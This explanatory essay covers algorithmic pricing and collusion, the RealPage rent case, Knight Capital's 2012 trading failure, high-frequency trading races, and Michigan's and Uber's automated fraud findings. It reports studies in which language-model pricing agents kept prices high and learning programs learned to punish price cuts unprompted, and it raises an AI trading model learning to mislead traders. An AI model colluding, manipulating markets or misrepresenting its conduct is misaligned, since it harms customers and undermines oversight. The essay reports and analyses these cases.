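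High prices are harder to sustain when owners can choose their software. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given the first version of the instructions with one given the second, the second agent charged less and earned more, which would tempt each owner to switch to the more aggressive instructions. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Use of the algorithm fell over time, and there was only limited evidence that it encouraged collusion when people had this choice. According to the paper, studies that ignore the choice may overestimate the danger. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes the size of the threat outside petrol retailing as disputed.

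### Higher prices without any punishment

Prices can also rise without learning or punishment if one firm reprices faster than the other. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, observe that some online retailers change prices more often than others and respond automatically to their rivals. In their model, these practices can raise prices even though each firm competes as hard as it profitably can.

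Suppose two online shops sell similar headphones. Each sells 84 pairs a week, minus two for every dollar of its own markup over cost, plus one for every dollar of the other's markup. If both set their prices every Monday without knowing the other's choice, each does best with a markup of $28 and earns $1,568 a week. Suppose one shop then buys software that resets its price every hour, while the other still chooses on Mondays. If the slow shop cuts its price by $1, the fast shop earns most by cutting its own by 25 cents. The slow shop knows this, so it expects to win fewer customers by cutting and chooses a markup of $30. The fast shop responds with a markup of $28.50.

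| Arrangement | Slow shop's markup | Fast shop's markup | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose on Monday | $28.00 | $28.00 | $1,568 | $1,568 |
| Fast shop responds every hour | $30.00 | $28.50 | $1,575 | $1,624.50 |
| Fast shop always matches the slow shop | $42.00 | $42.00 | $1,764 | $1,764 |

In the last row, the fast shop commits its software to matching the slow shop's price exactly. The slow shop can no longer win customers by being cheaper, so it chooses the $42 markup that a monopolist owning both shops would choose. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) describes an algorithm as a temporary commitment of this kind, because the seller cannot easily depart from it until the next update. In that paper's model, both sellers earn more than they would under competition.

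Both mechanisms rely on speed, and the slow shop has to know how the fast one will respond. The slow shop may learn this from experience or from an advertisement promising to match any price.

### Good for the owners, bad for their customers

The software works by the owners' standards. Their objective is simply profit, and the software increases it. The decisions are frequent and similar, rivals change their prices all day, and a wrong price costs little because the software can correct it within the hour. Under the delegation rule, the owner should delegate because reviewing each price would save the owner almost nothing. Drivers bear the loss, but the rule ignores them when the owner chooses the figures. A better model of demand would not help drivers, because it would only make the software better at earning profit.

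Clark and Ershov point out that a pricing rule in code is easier for a regulator to examine than an understanding between two managers. Regulators could forbid rules that make collusion more likely. They could also test the software in a simulated market by cutting a competitor's price and seeing how it responds. This test would also work on a black box, so regulators might not need an interpretable model.

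Deciding which responses to forbid is harder. "Match the other shop's price" is about as interpretable as a rule can be, and in the headphone example it leads to a monopoly price. Yet customers also expect a competitive shop to match a rival's price cut. A regulator would have to show how the rule affects prices over time, which depends on the other firms in the market as well as on the code.

A regulator learns even less from reading the instructions when the pricing agents are language models. Fish and colleagues added a sentence telling agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. In economic theory, this preference makes punishments less of a deterrent, but the average price stayed at about $1.69. Asking the model doesn't help either, because GPT-4 answered that it would not help a seller collude.

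Having a station manager review the algorithm's prices would also do little to keep them down, because a manager has no reason to reject a price for being too profitable. Fish and colleagues cite a study of managers in which those with greater cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while the others undercut competitors more often and earned less. According to Clark and Ershov, software sellers say most of their customers let the algorithm run without intervention.

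When a manager has to approve price changes, the delay might help drivers more than the manager's judgement does. In the first example, suppose approving B's response takes one extra period. A then earns its extra $7.24 twice, which is more than the $10.92 it loses later, so cutting its price is worthwhile. The cost of delay, *D*, is usually a reason to remove the human, but here the firm that responds late bears it, while customers benefit from the lower price.

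Slowing down only one firm could raise prices, however, as it does in the headphone example, where one shop is slower than the other. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, similarly found that petrol retailers' margins rose after one firm lost access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices in the settlement of a competition case. Because the firm could no longer react to every change, its prices became more of a commitment. A safer rule would make all competitors set their prices at the same time and keep them for the same period, which in the example brings the markup back to $28, but stations would then respond more slowly to a sudden change in the oil price.

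### Why the law has trouble with it

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements. Two station owners who agree on a price break the law, even if they use software to carry out the plan. If each buys software independently and the two programs arrive at a high price, lawyers call it *tacit* collusion. Clark and Ershov write that authorities look for communication between competitors because high prices alone are poor proof of collusion. Buying pricing software independently would not break competition law in most countries.

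The law article *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay, 2022) extends the problem to cases like the headphone shops, where prices rise without even tacit collusion. A prosecutor could prove everything about the two shops' software and still have no conspiracy to charge.

An owner might honestly say that nobody at the firm knew what the algorithm had learned, but US enforcers have become less patient with that answer. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, a senior Justice Department official told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The speech sets an expectation for firms that want credit for their compliance efforts, but it doesn't make tacit coordination an offence. Germany's Monopolies Commission, an advisory body, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm emerged, firms caught in prohibited conduct could have to prove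 that their algorithms had not contributed to it. It also suggested that the companies supplying the expertise could be made liable.

### RealPage and rents

Prosecutors have a stronger case when competitors give private information to the same software supplier. In August 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice sued RealPage, the largest commercial supplier of software for setting rents on US apartments. It added six property management companies as defendants the following January. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, to recommend rents to each of them. Rules called guardrails also overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents.

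The alleged agreement consisted of the landlords' contracts with RealPage. Each landlord agreed to share its data and use the software, and prosecutors said all the landlords knew it would align their prices. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation preceded the lawsuits, reports prosecutors' claim that one landlord raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. RealPage says its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer empty apartments. One landlord's increase cannot settle the dispute, because rents may have risen elsewhere over the same months.

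RealPage and the department filed a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025, subject to a federal court's approval. It included no financial penalty and no admission of wrongdoing (LegalTech Monitor, *DOJ Settles Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims With Landlord Tech Company RealPage*, 2025). Its main terms were:

| Subject | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | No private data from competing properties, with narrow exceptions |
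| Training the models | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Local detail | Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new ones trained on private data may not distinguish areas within the country |
| Overrides | RealPage may not stop or impede a landlord who rejects a recommended rent |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must set its own conditions for it |
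| Limits on price changes | Limits must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must choose its own |
| Supervision | A monitor for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months |

The right to override keeps rents down only if a landlord wants to charge less than the software recommends. Setting equal limits on increases and decreases may do more to keep rents down. If the software can raise a rent by 5% at once but lower it by only 1%, rents will rise quickly when demand is strong and fall slowly when it weakens, even if no landlord reads the recommendations. The settlement did not resolve the lawsuits by state attorneys general or a class action in Tennessee, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*.

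Legislators have also focused on shared software. New York has a law on rent-setting programs, though a judge has temporarily blocked part of it. A California law in force since January 2026 covers any *common pricing algorithm*, meaning one that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. Firms may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce another firm into adopting the price it recommends.

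Copying these measures in Germany would have limited effect on petrol stations. The RealPage settlement allows software to use data available to the general public, and German petrol prices are public by law. California's law still applies only where there is an agreement or coercion. Two neighbouring stations that bought different programs and never discussed prices or shared private data would probably comply with both.

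## Knight Capital and the value of speed in share trading

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, reconstructed the events in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

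### The eighth server

The fault was in a program called SMARS. It received a customer's order, the *parent order*, and sent one or more *child orders* to exchanges, depending on how many shares were available there. To buy 1,000 shares, for example, it might send ten orders for 100 each.

SMARS still contained the code for an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

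Knight later wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the *flag* (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one of them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

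The first warnings came about an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8.01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Before the market opened, Knight had received customer orders for the day's opening auction that carried the flag. The eighth server began sending child orders for them and continued after the customer orhad been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS. The program kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg then started on those servers too.

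By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 small customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 80 of those stocks, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

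### Ten million dollars a minute

The table assumes that the unwanted positions and the loss both grew at a steady rate over the 45 minutes, which puts the loss at about $10 million a minute. The delegation rule starts from the chance that any one decision is wrong. That chance was probably tiny here, because SMARS handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares and only 212 customer orders triggered the fault. The time Knight needed to notice and stop the fault mattered much more.

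| Time until the orders stop | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The first few minutes probably cost less than this, because the attempted repair later made the problem worse and because a large position is harder to sell without moving the price. If so, stopping early would have saved more than the table shows.

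Knight could not realistically have had people approve each trade. Four million trades in 45 minutes is nearly 1,500 a second, so it would have needed about 1,500 reviewers spending one second on each. Staff did monitor the totals, and when the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, which the positions would have passed in under a second at the average rate, but exceeding it did not stop SMARS. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alert, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

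SMARS was ordinary software rather than a black-box model. Knight's programmers could read every line of it, and the emails named the faulty function. Yet the interpretability that Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions did not prevent the loss. It helped afterwards, when the SEC could trace the failure to a counter that Knight had moved seven years earlier. But reading code takes time, and as the losses mounted, Knight's technicians removed the code that worked.

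### Checks as fast as the trading

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), in November 2010 with *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system.

SEC staff explain the main requirements of the market access rule in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). A broker must set credit limits for its customers and a capital limit for itself in advance, and block any order that would exceed them. It must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. A person may carry out these checks if a floor broker takes the order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand. If any electronic system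 is involved, the pre-trade checks must be automatic.

In electronic trading, people set the limits beforehand and software enforces them on every order. The law does not require a person to approve each order. The rule does not specify amounts, but a broker must be prepared to show why it chose a limit and how that limit restricts its possible losses. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

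In its order, the SEC suggests a simple control that Knight lacked, which is to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it. If a customer wants 500 shares and the program has already bought 500, the check rejects the next order without anyone having to establish why the program sent it.

A limit can also block a genuine order, much as a fraud model can refuse a genuine card payment. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which supervises American brokers, lists *soft blocks* among effective practices. A soft block holds an unusual order until an employee has reviewed it and recorded the reason for releasing it, whereas a *hard block* rejects the order outright. Reviewers therefore see only the exceptions, and how many they see depends on the broker's limits.

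A *kill switch* goes further by cutting a whole program off from the market. Knight had a control that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies if their losses passed a limit, but it had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned. The law firm WilmerHale concluded from the case that brokers need controls that halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally.

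Such a control should probably halt trading before anyone diagnoses the problem. At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-minute discussion about whether to stop would have cost $51 million. If a needless ten-minute shutdown cost the firm $500,000 in lost business, 920 of them would cost as much as this one failure.

### A penalty for missing controls

In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC's announcement (2013). The SEC's main findings were that Knight lacked adequate checks on the orders leaving SMARS, a firm-wide capital limit that would block further orders, and procedures for installing code and responding to an emergency. The SEC also found that Knight had broken rules on selling shares it did not own, and that its chief executive's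 certificate was defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, not that its controls complied.

The SEC said the violation had begun by July 2011, more than a year before the loss. Its order describes what the code did, but the charge of inadequate controls did not depend on this. If SMARS had been a neural network whose orders nobody could explain, the same gaps in controls would have broken the same rule. A broker cannot defend itself by saying that the program's reasoning is unknowable, because the rule requires the broker to have reasonable means of stopping the orders.

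The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the prospect of a fine gave the firm little extra reason to be careful. The rule is useful in practice because it makes brokers look for weaknesses before an accident. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce real price quotes. It corrected that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

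Similar weaknesses persist. FINRA's findings for 2026 describe brokers that set limits unsuited to their business, left some types of order out of their checks, or let an exchange or outside supplier choose the limits for them. Some had inadequate procedures for approving changes to limits during the day and later reversing them. FINRA does not say how many firms had each problem, so its findings cannot show whether controls have improved since 2012.

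The rule covers every order, however a person or program arrived at it, so a limit on total positions would restrain an AI trading model as well as it would have restrained Power Peg. It would be less effective against a model that stays within its limits but learns to profit by misleading other traders. This possibility deserves attention because the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations learned to punish price cuts without being instructed to. To catch such manipulation, a broker has to look for patterns across many completed trades, and FINRA found firms that had not done these reviews.

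### Five seconds without trading

An exchange can also stop trading for everyone. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and rebounded in the same afternoon. A fund manager was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm sold about 35,000 of them, worth $1.9 billion, in about 13 minutes, according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Other investors were selling too, and there were too few buyers.

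At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Some buyers returned, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, said prices recovered because the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. Nobody had to understand or repair the selling algorithm. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that it kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising.

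CME Group had a reason to praise its own safeguard, and a single episode cannot show that prices would have kept falling without it. An official advisory committee also thought the pause worked well, but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*). Programs can revise their orders in that time, but people would barely have learned what had happened.

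US exchanges also have longer halts, which the SEC made permanent at the New York Stock Exchange in March 2022. Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again if it falls by 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day, according to Bookmap's *Trading Circuit Breakers and Halts*. These halts would probably not have helped Knight, because its program bought and sold nearly equal amounts across different stocks and so may not have moved the index far. Price bands for individual shares, described in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, are better suited to an error concentrated in a few stocks.

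### Races lasting millionths of a second

Limits and halts make very fast trading safer, but investors may not need trading to be so fast. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share at £10.00. The price of futures on the share index jumps, and the share is now worth £10.03. The firm hurries to cancel its offer while others hurry to buy at the old price. Making money this way from public news is called *latency arbitrage*, and it depends almost entirely on reaching the exchange first.

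Ordinary market data record the winner of such a race but not the losers, whose orders fail. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, identified the losers too by using every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the failed attempts. The data, which the FCA had obtained under its legal powers, contained about 2.2 billion messages on the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The paper defines a race as at least two traders trying to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, with some succeeding and others failing.

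Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by five to ten microseconds (millionths of a second). About 4% of the time, the winner's message had reached the exchange slightly after the runner-up's, and small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed their order. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

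The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races. Other investors bear the cost indirectly, because a firm that offers to buy and sell shares expects to lose some races and so leaves a wider gap between its two prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this works like a tax of about 0.5 basis points, or 0.005%, on trading. Someone who sells £10,000 of shares would lose about 50p, and a fund that trades £10 billion a year would lose about £500,000. The gap that investors paid averaged just over 3 basis points, so market rules that eliminated the races would reduce this cost by about 17%.

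The researchers estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. Their estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending largely on how far apart in time two messages can be and still count as a race. The journal version, published in 2022, has the same main figures, according to Chicago Booth's *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading*. The worldwide total is much less certain than the London results because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange in 2015, and trading firms have become faster since then.

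### What a microsecond is worth, and to whom

Suppose the firm's outdated offer is for 1,000 shares, and trader A's order to buy them arrives one microsecond before trader B's. A buys at £10.00 and gains £30, while B gets nothing. The microsecond therefore cost B £30, which is the *private* cost of delay and the value B enters as *D* in the delegation rule. The *social* cost, the loss to everyone combined, is close to zero, because without A, B would have bought the same shares a microsecond later and the market would have reached the right price almost as soon.

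Because the private cost is so much larger, firms can spend heavily on speed without making anyone else better off. Suppose two equally fast firms share races worth £500,000 a year, so each earns £250,000. A faster connection costs £150,000 a year. If one firm buys it, it wins every race and keeps £350,000 after paying for the connection. The other earns nothing unless it buys one too. If both buy one, they share the races again, but each keeps only £100,000. In practice, trading firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges.

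Legislators set the ten-second limit for euro transfers, but the exchanges' own rules create the deadline in these races. Exchanges process orders one at a time and, when two orders offer the same price, fill the earlier one first. This made sense on a trading floor, where people could not distinguish arrivals a microsecond apart.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, and then process them together at a single price. A tenth of a second contains 100,000 microseconds, so the chance that a batch would end in the microsecond between A's order and B's, putting them in different batches, is one in 100,000.

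The firm that made the outdated offer would usually have time to cancel it before the auction. If it didn't, A and B would have to compete on price. Suppose A bids £10.02 and B bids £10.03 for the 1,000 shares. B wins and pays at least £10.02, so the firm loses at most £10 instead of £30. A's faster connection makes no difference to the result. With smaller losses, the firm could narrow the gap between its buying and selling prices, which would benefit other investors.

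### The case for fast trading

*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) reports that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and more liquid. A market is *liquid* if investors can trade quickly without moving the price much. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the change from human to electronic trading has clearly reduced overall costs. But most of the decline seems to date from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. So the evidence for leaving trades to software is much stronger than the evidence for making that software faster. Batch auctions would keep the software and remove most of the reward for being slightly faster than a rival.

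The fast firms profit from other people's outdated offers, but they also lose money when others take theirs. The six most active firms supplied about 42% of the offers that traders took in races. If batch auctions reduced their profits, some might make fewer offers, although the remaining firms would face less risk of losing money on theirs. A trader who wants to buy in one market and sell in another at the same moment would also have to wait up to a tenth of a second for the auction, without knowing the price. That delay is unlikely to matter to a pension fund that plans to hold its shares for years.

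In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batching would also make small flash crashes less likely, because more shares would be on offer near the current price. Batching would have done little for Knight, whose program could have sent bad orders to 27,000 successive auctions in 45 minutes. Even with slightly slower trading, a program would still need a limit on what it may buy.

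*Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* notes that large exchanges have not adopted batch auctions and examines whether their private incentives match what is best for the market. It mentions an alternative, the asymmetric speed bump, which delays orders to buy or sell at a posted price but lets the firm that posted the price cancel without delay. Either reform could cost an exchange money. Exchanges sell trading firms fast data feeds and space for computers near the exchange's own, and these would be worth much less if arriving a microsecond earlier no longer won the trade.

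## Automated accusations of fraud: Michigan's unemployment agency and Uber's drivers

Knight Capital's software was making nearly 1,500 trades a second, too fast for people to approve each one. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had months, and often years, to decide whether someone had obtained benefits by fraud, but from October 2013 to August 2015 it left many of these decisions to software.

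The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost $47 million, according to Courthouse News. The agency was eager to have it. In 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and state auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). A 2011 law funded fraud-detection software and cut the maximum benefit period from 26 weeks to 20, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

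### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

MiDAS applied what the agency called logic trees, fixed rules that led from one answer to the next. It did not learn from data. In December 2020, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described how the logic trees worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

When an employer's wage records disagreed with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic letters and 14 if they used the post. If no answer came in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that the error was unintentional. MiDAS could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

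The agency created some of the mismatches itself through *income spreading*, dividing a person's earnings evenly over a period. Suppose a cook earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Spread evenly, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each week that she truthfully reported earning nothing. Khadija Cole, one of the claimants who sued, received a notice that she had earned $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014.

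Many people never saw the questionnaire, some because they had moved house and others because they had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their online accounts. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, and the agency posted a questionnaire to her account the following May. She admitted she had been deleting the agency's emails. The agency did not warn on the form that it would treat a failure to respond as fraud, although its consultants had recommended making this clear.

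Two notices followed, with the same title and form number but different contents. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, and the other stated that the claimant had misled it. Neither explained why the agency thought the error was deliberate. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded repayment with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, then intercepted tax refunds. The agency could also take part of the claimant's wages. Cahoo's bill was $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

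The agency sometimes collected money even from people who had protested promptly. It told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had hidden nothing, and it later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, while Bauserman was still waiting.

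### Two error rates

A state review released in December 2016 found that MiDAS had wrongly accused at least 20,000 people, an error rate of 93%. That rate covers only the findings that MiDAS made without staff, though it is often quoted for the whole system. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. In May 2017 it reported, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, that it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year.

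Carr writes that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. If the 47.5% reversal rate held for all 28,000 cases, the two reviews together would have reversed about 33,000 findings, so 40,000 may be closer to the number accused than to the number wrongly accused. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, the unemployment agency's parent body, said the final review covered 49,910 people. A reversal did not always mean the person was owed the benefits. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, acknowledged reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake.

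The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but if the whole gap came from the staff, reviewing a bill like Bauserman's would have saved an average of about $9,000 (45% of $19,910). An hour of an examiner's time costs a tiny fraction of that. But the agency gained money from a wrongful finding unless the claimant appealed successfully, so the loss *L* in the delegation rule could be negative for the agency even though it was large for the family.

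Staff did not do better than 47.5% partly because they had to apply the same logic trees as MiDAS. An examiner who followed them would also find fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered. The agency's consultants had proposed that an examiner review each recommended decision. However, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software, which would have given busy examiners a good reason to agree.

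### Stopping a payment and judging a person

An error rate of 93% is not absurd in itself. In the earlier example of a million card payments, 86% of the flags were false alarms, yet declining every flagged payment could still save the bank money. The diner whose card the bank refuses can usually pay another way, and the bank has only judged the payment too risky, without accusing anyone of theft.

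A finding of fraud is a statement about what a person did and intended, and it can harm them for years. Carr describes claimants who lost their homes, went bankrupt and still failed credit checks long afterwards. The threshold formula for declining a card, *m* / (*m* + *A*), gives some idea of how much more certainty a fraud finding needs. If a false accusation does $20,000 of harm and missing a real fraud costs $5,000, the agency should accuse only when the probability of fraud is above 80%. About 7% of the findings MiDAS made alone proved correct.

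Even a probability of 81% would be a poor basis for an accusation if it came only from how other people with similar records had behaved. The agency would still need evidence about this claimant, such as a pay slip for a week when she reported no work, and she would need a chance to answer it.

The decisions were not urgent either. The card issuer has less than a second to stop a payment, but MiDAS often examined payments that had ended long before. It recorded a finding of fraud against Cahoo in May 2015, nearly two years after her last benefit payment and more than a year after the questionnaire. The decision could have waited another day for a person to review it, so the cost of delay *D* in the delegation rule was close to zero.

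An agency sometimes does have to decide quickly. If a criminal is claiming benefits in the names of 50 strangers, each weekly payment that goes out is probably gone for good, and software could reasonably hold the next one while someone checks. But a hold can harm a family that needs the money for rent, so it should be short and end in payment if nobody finds evidence of fraud. A hold gives the agency time to investigate the person properly, whereas MiDAS was used to reach decisions quickly without that investigation.

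### Uber's human reviewers

Drivers in Britain and Portugal made a similar complaint about Uber. The company had closed their accounts, ending their work for it, after its systems detected what it regarded as signs of fraud. Its messages gave only general reasons, such as irregular trips or software that manipulated the app, so an honest driver had few specifics to dispute.

The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber replied that software had only flagged the cases and that a specialist team had examined each one before closing an account. A district court accepted this in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in the cases of several drivers. It found that Uber had not shown what its reviewers had contributed to the decisions or what qualified them to make them, and that the drivers had had no chance to discuss the allegations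 with a reviewer in person. The court concluded that human involvement was little more than symbolic, so the dismissals counted as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a reviewer has really decided anything, and this was also true in Michigan. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Mendyk. But in the agency's own log, each stage of those decisions was labeled "batch", which meant that the step was automatic. The steps took seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

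A log like Michigan's is better evidence of human review than a reviewer's job title. Uber could also show how long its reviewers spent on a case, what they looked at besides the software's alert and how often they cleared a driver. If they had confirmed all of 1,000 alerts, either the software was nearly perfect or they were not checking the alerts properly, and the experiments with fraud analysts give little reason to assume the software was that accurate.

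The court also ordered Uber to give the dismissed drivers enough information about the automated decisions to understand and challenge the reasons for them. In related rulings on the same day, it ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to allocate trips and set fares, and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, to explain the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it kept on its drivers. Both companies objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the court thought this too weak a reason to leave the drivers without an explanation.

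In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber still had not properly complied in the cases of some dismissed drivers. It put the penalties Uber owed at €584,000, which is small for a company of Uber's size but large for the number of drivers involved. The rulings concerned how Uber had reached its decisions and did not establish that the drivers were innocent.

Uber, too, may need to freeze payouts within minutes if a driver appears to be collecting fares for invented trips, but it can take longer to decide whether the driver committed fraud. If a driver who earns £120 a day is suspended for three days and then cleared, Uber could repay the lost £360. Repaying lost earnings would also give Uber a reason to finish reviews quickly.

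### A gap in responsibility

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee it and have some control over it. For example, a lift's maker is responsible for defects, and its operator is responsible for overloading it. But a machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept that the usual ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

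The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, she argued, the nearest human operator can take the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so pilots who were used to supervising it had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They received much of the blame, although the design of the automation had helped to put them in that position.

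Matthias argues that no one can properly be blamed for what such a system does, while Elish argues that the blame falls on someone who had too little control to deserve it. Michigan's case is a test of both ideas because years of litigation show who had control and who bore the consequences.

### Who paid in Michigan

Three lawsuits dealt with different parts of the damage. In the first, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the agency agreed to stop collecting on the automated findings, review them, and keep the reforms it had made since switching off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). By August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*,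 2017). Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches.

Refunds did not cover losses such as a house, so claimants in *Bauserman* sought damages for the state's breach of their right to due process, meaning fair notice and a hearing before the state takes someone's property. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in July 2022 that people can sue the state for such damages unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. The main dissenting opinion was that only the legislature could create such a right to sue. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. The settlement may have covered so few people partly because an earlier ruling in the case required claims to be filed within six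 months of the state first taking the person's property.

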